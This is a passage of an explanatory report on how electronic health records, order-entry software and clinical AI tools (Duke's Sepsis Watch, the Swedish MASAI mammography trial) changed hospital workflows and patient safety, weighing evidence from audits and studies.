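The US military uses the same Cerner product, under the name MHS GENESIS, and its version also has an unknown queue. The Defense Department's inspectors examined that queue after the Spokane report. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) found that 347,918 scheduling requests had gone into it between January 2021 and December 2023, or more than 300 a day. Nobody was required to watch the queue, and clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know it existed.

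The official in charge said the agency did not monitor the queue because he or she did not believe it affected care. The official had once used a report on the queue at a Texas hospital and found that certain heart orders kept going into the queue because they lacked a location. Adding a default location solved that problem. During the audit, the official posted a tip sheet on how to use the report but did not require anyone to follow it. Clinicians at the two hospitals had not heard of it.

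The auditors checked what had happened to each patient in a sample of 110 requests from the two hospitals. In 93 cases the patient received the care, and in 13 the patient or staff had cancelled the request. The auditors could not determine the outcome of the remaining four, which involved referrals to outside facilities. They found no case in which a patient missed care because of the queue.

This is the best evidence that an unwatched queue can do less damage than the Spokane report suggests. Clinicians told the auditors that patients got their care because the original order stayed in the chart, where staff could see it. That helps if the patient comes back for another reason, but the homeless veteran in Spokane had no such visit because the missing order was for the next appointment.

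The audit also does not rule out harm. The auditors checked whether patients received care, so a scan that took place months late would presumably count as a success. Some requests were cancelled because patients had not scheduled the appointment, but the queue holds the requests that prompt staff to help patients schedule. A sample of 110 from two hospitals could easily miss a rare failure. If one request in 100 led to missed care, that would be about 3,500 requests over the three years. The auditors did not project their results to the whole queue because they doubted that the data on it were reliable.

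The auditors recommended that the military check the queue at least quarterly and warn clinicians about errors before a request goes to the queue. The agency agreed or partly agreed, but the auditors judged that its plans did not do what they had asked. Both recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out in July 2025, three years after VA's inspectors described the harm in Spokane.

### Other gaps in follow-up

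Removing the unmatched locations did not fix other ways the new system could lose track of a patient. In 2022 a veteran in Columbus, Ohio, missed an appointment. Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that the software failed to add him to the list of missed appointments, which would have prompted staff to contact him and rebook. His health deteriorated and he later died. VA OIG's *Facility Leaders and Staff Have Concerns about VA's New Electronic Health Record* (2024) says the error may have contributed to his death. The Columbus staff had a routine for working through the list, but it did not cover patients the software had left off.

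The same memorandum describes visits in 2024 to two hospitals in Oregon and Washington, where inspectors found that both old and new problems persisted. Staff at the Oregon hospital had submitted hundreds of reports about the programme for homeless veterans. They said the new system lacked alerts for things like unsigned orders and abnormal test results. They had also begun referring some veterans for toxic exposure screening through a message centre or by email, because the software required a bill to close those appointments and the hospital was not allowed to issue one.

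Staff elsewhere have also created their own safeguards. A nurse at Spokane told Donovan Smith and Butler that she keeps a separate spreadsheet of her patients' appointments because reminders have disappeared from the system. This new informal check protects only her own patients, and only while she maintains it.

Hidden handoffs can occur at VA without new record software. VA OIG's *Inspector General’s Report on VA’s Major Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) describes a process that lets veterans book their own appointments with outside doctors. Staff put some veterans into this process without telling them, including some with urgent or complex needs, so these patients may not have known they were now responsible for booking. VA has since stopped requiring its hospitals to offer the option.

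### The rollout since 2025

VA paused the rollout in April 2023 because of the system's problems, except at one hospital it shares with the military, which switched in March 2024. At a hearing in February 2025 (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *From Reset to Rollout*, 2025), the subcommittee's chairman said that 69% of users were dissatisfied with the system. Neil Evans, the programme's acting director, said that the system had become more stable and that VA would keep improving it while expanding to more hospitals. According to VA OIG's podcast, the acting Inspector General told the hearing that VA had dealt with many of the safety problems his office had found, but that the system still had serious trouble with schedule changes and missed appointments.

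The amount of harm is still in dispute. Donovan Smith and Butler obtained VA figures, updated in August 2025, that linked the new system to 4,601 cases of harm of all kinds, including ten classed as catastrophic and 46 as major. A VA spokesman replied that more than 99% of the cases involved no harm and that leaders had told staff to flag every potential issue. He may be right about most of them, since VA's "minor" category requires no injury. But his figure would mean that at most 46 cases involved harm, and VA's own reviewers had put 56 in the two worst categories.

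The rollout resumed in April 2026, when four Michigan hospitals switched to the new system in one weekend. VA's *The RoundUP* says this brought the system to more than 10,000 new users and more than 200,000 veterans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that by November VA had launched the system at 13 sites in six months and planned 26 more for 2027. VA officials told GAO that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, although a user survey was not yet complete.

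Many of the inspectors' recommendations remain open. In January 2026, as VA prepared to resume the rollout, VA OIG counted 32 that VA had not fully implemented. In August, Baumgartner (2026), a congressman from Washington state, wrote to the head of VA that several significant ones were still unresolved, including two from an audit of major system failures. GAO found that VA had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. In November, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a former Oracle employee's allegation that she was laid off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk.

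This evidence does not show whether anyone is checking the unknown queue at the new sites, although VA said in 2022 that every hospital would name people to check it daily. The inspectors later accepted that VA had implemented their recommendation on managing the queue. A report by VA OIG (2025) still lists the queue among the programme's critical missteps, but as a past finding. The inspectors do not appear to have published a count of queued orders since June 2022, when they found 522. They got that number by running a report on the morning of a meeting, so a current count for all 19 sites should not be hard to produce.

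## Order entry in children's intensive care: Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford

An order can reach the right people too late. In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved its orders from paper to software made by Cerner, the company that VA later hired. Over the next five months, the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled. Children's hospitals in Seattle and at Stanford later introduced order entry without a rise in deaths, and Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) reports that both were also Cerner customers. Christopher Longhurst, the doctor who led the Stanford study, told the magazine that what matters is "how you implement it", not the software itself.

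### The rise in deaths at Pittsburgh

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether order entry had reduced deaths among 1,942 children who came to Pittsburgh from other hospitals for specialist care between October 2001 and March 2003. Their median age was nine months, and many had breathing problems or infections, according to Carr and First (2014) in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*. More than half needed intensive care.

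Of the 1,394 children who arrived in the 13 months before the change, 39 (2.80%) died. Of the 548 who arrived in the five months after it, 36 (6.57%) died. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer.

The odds of death are the number of children who died divided by the number who survived. An odds ratio compares these odds in two groups, and the raw figures give a ratio of about 2.4. Han and colleagues adjusted for other risk factors, such as shock and severe coma, and got 3.28 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The adjustment raised the ratio, so the later children were probably no sicker than the earlier ones by the measures the researchers had.

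The five months fell in autumn and winter, when infants catch more chest infections. But The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that the association held when the researchers compared matching five-month periods, and that another study at the same hospital found significantly less harm from drugs after the change. If the hospital had tracked only drug errors, it would have judged the project a success.

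### What staff used to do before a child arrived

When orders were written on paper, staff in the intensive care unit were used to ordering drugs and tests while a sick child was still on the way, according to a BusinessWeek article quoted in a critical blog post, *UPMC as ground for IT tests on children* (2009). Joseph Carcillo, an intensive care doctor and co-author of the Pittsburgh study, said in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that writing an order took seconds, and a nurse at the bedside could then go to a dispensing cabinet and make up the drug immediately.

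The software arrived together with several changes in hospital policy, and between them they altered each of these steps:

| On paper | After October 2002 | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ordered drugs and tests while the child was travelling | No orders until the child had arrived and the hospital had registered them | A registration rule that the software enforced |
| A doctor wrote an order in seconds | 10 to 20 clicks for a child entering intensive care, with no usable order sets | The software and how the hospital set it up |
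| A nurse took urgent drugs from a cabinet | Drugs came from a central pharmacy, after a nurse had activated the order and a pharmacist had processed it | Hospital policy |
| Doctors and nurses worked near the child and each other | Entering orders took them away from the bedside and further apart | Where staff had to do the work |

*Order sets* are ready-made groups of orders for common situations, so a doctor without them has to enter each drug and test separately.

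The registration rule is sensible for most patients, since an order attached to a registered patient is less likely to go to the wrong one. When orders were on paper, doctors could write them for a child who was still in an ambulance, so staff could use the journey to prepare. The people who set the rule may never have considered that staff worked during the journey.

Carcillo also said that a child would sometimes get worse suddenly after the doctor had entered a drug order, and the doctor would want to order something else. But the pharmacist was working on the first order, which locked the doctor out for a while. At other times the computer froze.

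Lost conversation at the bedside is harder to measure than lost time. A doctor who writes an order beside the nurse can mention which drug has to come first, and the nurse can question the dose or point out that the child looks worse. When the doctor enters the order at a terminal, the nurse may receive it without that conversation. The Hospitalist notes that the new process may also have left staff with less time to observe the child.

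Researchers found related problems in other intensive care units. *The Effects of CPOE on ICU Workflow*, an observational study, found that staff had to coordinate more with each other after order entry became compulsory, partly because the software was designed as if carrying out an order were a linear process. In two adult units, duplicate drug orders increased dramatically. *Factors contributing to an increase in duplicate medication order errors after CPOE implementation* (2011) attributes this partly to a change in ward rounds. One team member used to write all the drug orders during a round, but the software let several people enter them at about the same time. A single writer would presumably have noticed a request for a drug they had just written down, so the change removed an informal check.

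### Objections to the Pittsburgh study

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their study's design ruled out conclusions about cause, so it could not show that the software killed anyone. They also cautioned that transferred children might not represent all of the hospital's patients.

*Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a 2006 letter to the journal from Rosenbloom, Harrell and colleagues, listed five things that changed at once: the registration rule, the move to a central pharmacy, the greater distance between doctors and nurses, the order entry software, and staff roles across the hospital. Only one of these was software, and a before-and-after study cannot separate their effects.

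This is a strong objection to blaming Cerner's product, but it does not make the project as a whole less likely to have caused the deaths. Hospitals rarely install order entry without changing anything else, so the combined effect is what matters to patients. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality..."* that such problems were not limited to Pittsburgh, and that failures in introducing clinical software were "all too common".

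The hospital switched over in six days, which may have made matters worse. Clinicians had received their training three months earlier, and some had probably forgotten much of it by the time they had to enter orders for a child in shock. Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, was surprised by both the speed of the change and the timing of the training.

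The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), which runs the hospital, disputed the findings. Its chief medical information officer, Daniel Martich, told BusinessWeek that the study was flawed and that other changes, such as centralising the pharmacy, had also disrupted care. He said the hospital had since fixed the problems and halved its medication errors, and that technology had helped lower mortality over the long run. Dr Eugene Wiener, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT*, did not believe that "a single patient died because of this".

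The study could be flawed and still have identified problems that needed fixing, though the blog post questions this. It could be right that drugs arrived late but wrong about how many deaths this caused. The post's request for published evidence of the repairs is still justified. It also points out that UPMC had signed a three-year deal with Cerner to develop and market technology, which gave UPMC a financial interest in the software's reputation.

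### What Seattle did differently

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same system in late 2003, about two years before the Pittsburgh results were published. It could still learn from Pittsburgh's problems because leaders from the two hospitals had worked together beforehand to identify them.

The Seattle team prepared standard order sets and looked for other ways to speed up ordering. It still let staff get emergency drugs without going through the software, and it stressed that doctors and nurses still needed to talk face to face. These measures address three of the problems at Pittsburgh: slow ordering, slow access to urgent drugs and the loss of bedside conversation.

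Carcillo thought that doctors should ideally have another way to get urgent drugs, but he expected the Pittsburgh hospital to reply that in that case it shouldn't have the system at all. Requiring every order to go through the software is attractive because the software can check only the orders it receives. Seattle allowed an emergency route around the software, giving up some of that checking for the few patients who could not wait.

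Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, compared death rates in Seattle's children's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after computerized order entry began. The rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46% overall, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals. Either fall could be due to chance. They also analyzed the first five months separately, to match Pittsburgh's follow-up, and again found no increase.

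### Fewer deaths at Stanford

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced order entry in November 2007 and could draw on several earlier projects. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that he and his colleagues learned particularly from the children's hospitals in Seattle, Los Angeles and Boston, and customised Cerner's product "a tremendous amount". In *Finally some good news about CPOE*, published in Today's Hospitalist, he says that his hospital met every six months with 15 other children's hospitals that used the same system, and that they shared order sets and both good and bad results.

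Stanford also watched for the harm that Pittsburgh had reported. Its board received 32 measures, including deaths, how often staff still gave orders by voice, and the time from an urgent order to its result. Longhurst's team started timing at the order, whereas laboratories usually start when a sample arrives, which would miss any delay between the doctor's decision and the sample's arrival.

Over the following 18 months, the hospital's death rate was 20% lower than before. Friedman (2010), writing for Stanford, reports that this meant about two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges, or 36 in all. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients*, which found no significant change in deaths at another hospital, gives the 95% confidence interval for Stanford's reduction as 0.8% to 40%. The true fall could have been close to nothing or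 twice as large as reported.

Longhurst emphasised that the result was a correlation. While the hospital was introducing order entry, it adjusted intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams and started a training programme for new nurses. Any of these changes could have saved lives. The researchers compared the hospital's deaths with those expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals. This comparison helps account for general improvements in children's care, but not for improvements particular to Stanford.

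Harm from drugs was already too rare to fall significantly, so fewer drug errors probably do not explain the result. Longhurst's main suggested explanation was faster care. The time from ordering an urgent drug to giving it fell by 20%, and urgent scans and laboratory tests also came back faster. He linked this to Pittsburgh, where staff could no longer place orders before the child arrived. If he is right, order entry can save lives by shortening the wait for care or cause deaths by lengthening it.

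### Whether preparation explains the difference

The argument that preparation made the difference rests partly on the fact that all three hospitals used Cerner's software. If the software were dangerous in itself, Seattle and Stanford should have had trouble too. Longhurst also cites a study of more than 60 hospitals in which order entry systems varied widely in how well they stopped medication errors, and the best performers included systems from several vendors.

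Pittsburgh and Stanford used the same vendor, but their software differed. Stanford launched five years later and changed the product heavily, so a better version of the program could explain some of what looks like the effect of better preparation. Software differences are less of a concern when comparing Pittsburgh with Seattle, because they launched only about a year apart.

The studies also counted different patients. Pittsburgh's covered transferred children throughout the hospital, Seattle's covered everyone in one intensive care unit, and Stanford's covered nearly all inpatients. At Pittsburgh, the children most exposed to the registration rule were transfers who urgently needed drugs. Such children would make up a small part of Stanford's total, so the overall death rate there could fall even if more of them died.

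The Seattle study reported separately on transferred children, but there were few of them. Its percentages are consistent with 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. Only about 60 such children would have arrived in the first five months, and about six of them would have died at the old rate. If the rate had doubled, there would have been about six more deaths, which might have been hard to distinguish from chance in such a small group. The lack of any upward trend is reassuring, but it does not rule out a smaller increase.

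The length of follow-up also matters. Longhurst says the extra deaths at Pittsburgh all came in the first three months. If so, a 13-month average would have looked much better than the five-month figure, and the published odds ratio describes a difficult start rather than a lasting effect. The early deaths would then be more likely to have been preventable through training and a slower launch.

Evidence from a fourth hospital suggests that order entry does not usually cause an increase in deaths as large as Pittsburgh's. Keene, Ashton and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, studied newborns and children in intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. In two six-month periods before order entry, 29 of 917 patients died (3.16%), compared with nine of 374 (2.41%) in the six months immediately after. The adjusted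 odds ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 1.57. The interval allows for a modest rise or a large fall, but it lies entirely below Pittsburgh's, which starts at 1.94. The study had about an 82% chance of detecting the increase it tested for. Like Seattle's, however, it included children from the emergency and operating rooms as well as transferred children.

| Hospital | Patients | Follow-up after the change | Death rate before and after |
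|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 5 months | 2.80% to 6.57% |
| Seattle | All children in one intensive care unit | 13 months | 4.22% to 3.46% |
| Montefiore | Newborns and children in intensive care | 6 months | 3.16% to 2.41% |
| Stanford | Nearly all inpatients | 18 months | 20% lower after adjustment |

In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (2006), Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues collected comments on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies from seven experts in Europe and the US. They concluded that the two studies were "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory, because the research designs and the way the hospitals introduced the software both differed. In their view, results often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. They warned against both general scepticism based on one bad result and optimism based on a few good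 ones.

The authors' jobs may also have influenced what they looked for. The Pittsburgh study came from doctors who treated critically ill children. Del Beccaro and Longhurst were in charge of clinical information systems at their hospitals, so they were reporting on their own projects, which they knew better than an outsider would.

Preparation is still the most plausible explanation for much of the difference. The death rates alone are weak evidence for it, but the Pittsburgh staff described specific delays, and Seattle removed several of them before its launch. Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons from Pittsburgh essential to their success. Seattle's order sets and emergency drug route would have been useful even if the extra deaths at Pittsburgh had another cause, because a child in shock needs drugs quickly.

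### The notes that pharmacists wrote on paper charts

Order entry can also remove informal communication on ordinary wards, where a few minutes' delay matters less. UK hospital pharmacists spend much of their time on the wards checking prescriptions, and on paper charts they could correct small things themselves. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (2018), Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues held four focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors in Birmingham and London. One pharmacist recalled a tendency to "scribble all over" a paper prescription to get it right. A pharmacist might add an extra time of day, or "MR" to show that the patient needed a slow-release tablet.

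The software at both hospitals stopped most pharmacists from doing this because they had no legal right to prescribe, so they had to ask a doctor to make even a minor correction. Pontefract and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists may have been exceeding their authority on paper, so the software could be seen as enforcing the proper rule. But doctors at both hospitals thought pharmacists should be able to make these changes, and the rule gave the doctors more work.

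The software also created new mistakes for pharmacists to catch. When a doctor selected a drug, it proposed a standard dose, and doctors sometimes accepted that dose without noticing that the patient normally took a different amount. One Birmingham doctor guessed that 30–40% of pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the standard.

Doctors could easily see on the screen that a prescription had changed, but often not why. One described seeing an apparent error in a prescription from another unit and wondering whether it was deliberate. Finding no explanation in the notes, the doctor assumed it was a mistake and changed it. Doctors covering nights and weekends tended to leave such questions for someone who knew the patient. Either choice could be wrong, and a brief explanation from the original prescriber would have settled the question. At Birmingham the medical notes were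 still on paper, so a doctor who wrote down a reason might put it where nobody looking at the prescription would see it.

Birmingham's software did offer a replacement for the handwritten note. A pharmacist could attach a message of up to 255 characters to a prescription, which made a letter R appear beside it. The message was not addressed to anyone, and nobody had to open it. *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* (Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 34,506 of these messages from 2012. Staff had marked 46.6% as dealt with. For 9,991 messages, the researchers could check whether anyone had made the change the pharmacist asked for, and someone had in 35.8% of cases. Requests about high-risk drugs were slightly less likely than others to lead to the change.

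Doctors did not ignore all of the remaining requests. They may have disagreed with the pharmacist or solved the problem in another way. Nobody had counted how often doctors acted on handwritten notes, so the electronic messages may have worked no worse. Still, the figures show that a pharmacist who leaves a message cannot assume that a doctor has taken over the problem.

Staff at Birmingham also liked the messages. Doctors could reread them instead of trying to remember whether the pharmacist had said 15 or 50 milligrams, and other pharmacists could follow up if the patient moved to another ward. The messages left a record and interrupted doctors less.

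The London hospital's software had no such function, so its pharmacists took each request to a doctor in person. They made the change together or checked later that the doctor had made it correctly. This took everyone more time, but it let the doctor explain an odd prescription before anyone altered it. Only two London doctors took part in the research, so it cannot show which arrangement catches more errors.

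## Screening: sepsis alerts and breast X-rays

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina uses software called Sepsis Watch to estimate which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis. A nurse then phones the doctor in charge, much as the London pharmacists took their corrections to a doctor in person. The designers planned the call, but the nurses had to work out for themselves how to get doctors to listen. In Swedish breast screening, AI took over much of a step that official guidelines already specified, and researchers were able to test the change on more than 100,000 women.

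### A phone call about sepsis

Doctors can treat sepsis if they recognise it early, but its symptoms are easy to mistake for something else. Duke had already tried pop-up warnings in its electronic health record. For some high-risk patients these appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of them. So when Sepsis Watch began in November 2018, Duke had its rapid response nurses, who deal with urgent problems around the hospital, look at its warnings first.

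*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that assesses patients' sepsis risk every hour. It uses the vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history in each patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows each patient as a card coloured yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, or black if the patient already meets the definition.

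The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor about patients with red or black cards. Only the doctor can diagnose sepsis. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows the case to make sure the patient gets a standard set of tests and treatments, known as a bundle.

Duke tested the model before launch on six months of emergency visits. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis about 94% of the time. But most emergency patients don't develop sepsis, so even a model this accurate at ranking patients can raise many false alarms. Only about one in five patients who scored high enough to turn a card red developed sepsis, so a nurse could expect most calls about red cards to be false alarms.

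### What the nurses added

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project for several years. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) examines the tool's development, and *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, follows it into use. Elish and Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks working relationships, which somebody has to repair before the system can work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair, which Elish and Watkins say often stays invisible.

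Part of the nurses' work was choosing when to call. Sandhu and colleagues, who interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors in early 2019, report that nurses grouped patients from the same part of the emergency department into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that the nurses settled on a single call a day, when doctors were least busy. A daily call would make little sense for a model that looks four hours ahead. The nurses evidently didn't always wait, since one doctor told Sandhu and colleagues of reliably getting a call about an hour after ordering blood cultures.

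They also read the patient's chart before phoning, though the designers had not asked them to. They looked up why the patient had come in, the test results and the emergency staff's notes. Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the team, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that they did this "to arm ourselves for that phone call".

The chart review began as an informal check that Duke's nurses invented. Besides preparing a nurse for questions, it could show that a high score had another explanation or that the doctor had already started treatment. Duke had made the review official by 2020, when Sandhu and colleagues listed it as a normal step in the process. The team had also stopped requiring a call when doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treating it, which a nurse can find out only by looking at the record.

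The nurses' most delicate task was handling the doctors. They were advising senior doctors they had often never met, which reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" on hearing the plan, according to Hao. Some doctors worried that they could be sued if they declined to treat a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Others found the calls disruptive, especially when the nurse had nothing new to tell them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how nurses responded by asking how the doctor was, partly out of courtesy and partly to judge the doctor's mood.

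Doctors also asked why the software had flagged a patient, and the nurses couldn't tell them, because the model gives no reasons. Some staff made up their own explanations. WIRED reports that one nurse wrongly believed the system searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust the software because it was probably smarter than clinicians, advice that could encourage automation bias.

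All this tact took time. Nurses felt uneasy about phoning the doctor with little information, so they sometimes waited for more results to reach the record. If the doctor was resuscitating another patient, it could take an hour or two to get through. Sandhu and colleagues recognised that such delays could affect safety and recommended planning for them.

The calls could also create a hidden handoff. One doctor described being very alert to sepsis and "just waiting for their call". That may be healthy vigilance, but a doctor waiting for a call could be relying on a nurse who is waiting for test results. No one interviewed reported this happening. But another doctor said that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call, so the lack of a call did not mean a patient was safe.

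These accounts come from 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped develop the system, and several of the researchers were named inventors of the model. The accounts are good evidence of what the nurses did but cannot show how often they did it.

### A map drawn by the people who built it

In 2024, researchers mapped the whole project, from a 2015 competition for ideas to the upkeep of the software after launch. They drew on 20 interviews with six members of the innovation team, who were engineers, a data scientist and programme managers.

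The map shows how much of the organisation had to change. The rapid response nurses belonged to the cardiology service, which wasn't responsible for the quality of sepsis care, so the hospital created a new programme and moved them into it. Without that move, they might not have found time for the app. The team consulted senior doctors throughout but left out senior nurses until shortly before the launch. It also gave tablets to the nurses who coordinate patients' movement through the emergency department, but learned a few months later that these nurses were too busy to use them.

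None of the six interviewees was a nurse who used Sepsis Watch, so their interviews are a better guide to how the team built and installed the tool than to what happened on the phone. Elish had to spend days watching and interviewing the nurses and doctors to learn about the calls. The map also took so much work that the researchers advised against making one for every AI project.

### Whether fewer patients died

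Managers and clinicians at Duke believed that Sepsis Watch had sharply reduced deaths, but Hao calls their evidence anecdotal and says results from a registered trial were due in 2021. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 32,003 participants between November 2018 and July 2019. It is unclear whether Duke ever published the trial's results on deaths. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* mentions preliminary results, but they concerned the share of patients who received the full bundle.

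More complete treatment does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. *The effect of severe sepsis and septic shock management bundle (SEP-1) compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed research on the bundle that US hospitals must report on, the same one Duke was trying to deliver. According to REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*, the studies were split almost evenly between those that found fewer deaths and those that found no benefit, and they differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results. Of the favourable studies, one did not adjust for other differences between patients, and another found a benefit only in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis.

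If deaths at Duke did fall, the model may not be the only cause. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the field study, Royer (2020) notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. The same nurses might have achieved much of the benefit by calling about patients flagged by a simpler score. Comparing the model with such a score, with nurses calling in both cases, would help a hospital that is considering buying the software without hiring the nurses.

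Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*, from about 2022, reported research suggesting that early warnings could greatly reduce deaths. In a February 2026 entry on the AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, reportedly described a sepsis alert that could have led staff to give intravenous fluids to a patient on dialysis, but a clinician prevented this. Extra fluid is a common treatment for sepsis, but it can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys cannot remove it.

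The reported incident shows why the person who receives an alert needs to know the patient or read the chart, though one incident is not enough to establish how often alerts mislead staff. Results from one hospital may not hold at another, because the patients and staff will differ. Duke trained its model on data from its own patients for this reason, and Elish told Hao that the local design was key to its success. A hospital that installs sepsis software would need to count its own false alarms and missed cases, and find out who acts on each warning.

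### Replacing the second reader in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each set of X-rays, as European guidelines recommend, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. In the part of southern Sweden where the trial took place, the second reader can see what the first one decided. Two radiologists discuss each difficult case at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests.

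The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), tested whether one radiologist instead of two could safely read most images. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI group, the software scored the images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

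The AI therefore determined how many people looked at an image, but a radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman. Readers could see the score from the start. For images scoring 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but readers were told to look at the images without the marks first. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In practice they used a good deal of judgement and recalled only 39% of this group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

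*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Interval cancers include those that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The table combines the final results with earlier results from Hernström and colleagues.

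| Measure | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour. At that pace, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken one radiologist almost 970 hours. Nobody timed the radiologists, so the actual saving could be different.

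The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is just under the 20% limit, so the method passed, but the decrease could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not be true in general.

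The increase in cancers found at screening is much less likely to be due to chance. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have grown and been harder to treat later, but others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

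The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade form of the most common non-invasive cancer, the form least likely to become dangerous. It also had fewer interval cancers that were large or aggressive. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up.

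### Why researchers could test this change

The second reading was a documented check, so the researchers knew what they were replacing. The rule set the number of readers, and the hospital's image archive recorded every reading. The researchers could therefore count the readings the AI eliminated and look for harm among the women whose X-rays no longer had a second reader.

They could also tell when a reader had been wrong. Biopsies confirmed the cancers found at screening, and Sweden's cancer registry shows which other women are diagnosed later. Sepsis is harder to study this way because experts reviewing the same patient often disagree about whether the patient has it. Even a well-run trial of Sepsis Watch would have to choose one of several definitions of sepsis, and the choice might change the result.

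The random assignment also helped because it happened after the radiographer had taken the images. Neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group she was in, and the earlier steps stayed the same for both groups. The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined. They could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women, but it was finding about six.

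None of this could have been done for the checks made by the clerk who looks at the date on an inhaler request, or the technician who might have questioned 38½ tablets. Nobody had counted those checks while people were still doing them, so there was nothing to compare with the automated version.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says starting to use the method is "a rather low bar", because in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. Many Swedish regions have already begun. Her description is fair compared with what happened at Duke, where the hospital had to create a new job and reorganise a nursing team. Radiologists in Sweden still read images and decide on recalls, and the main change is that most images have one reader instead of two.

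### What a second reader might notice besides cancer

The second reading may also have included informal checks. A woman may tell the radiographer that she has felt a lump, and the radiographer may make a note for the radiologist, who never meets her. If the first reader overlooks the note, the second may still notice it, but this check is lost when there is only one reader.

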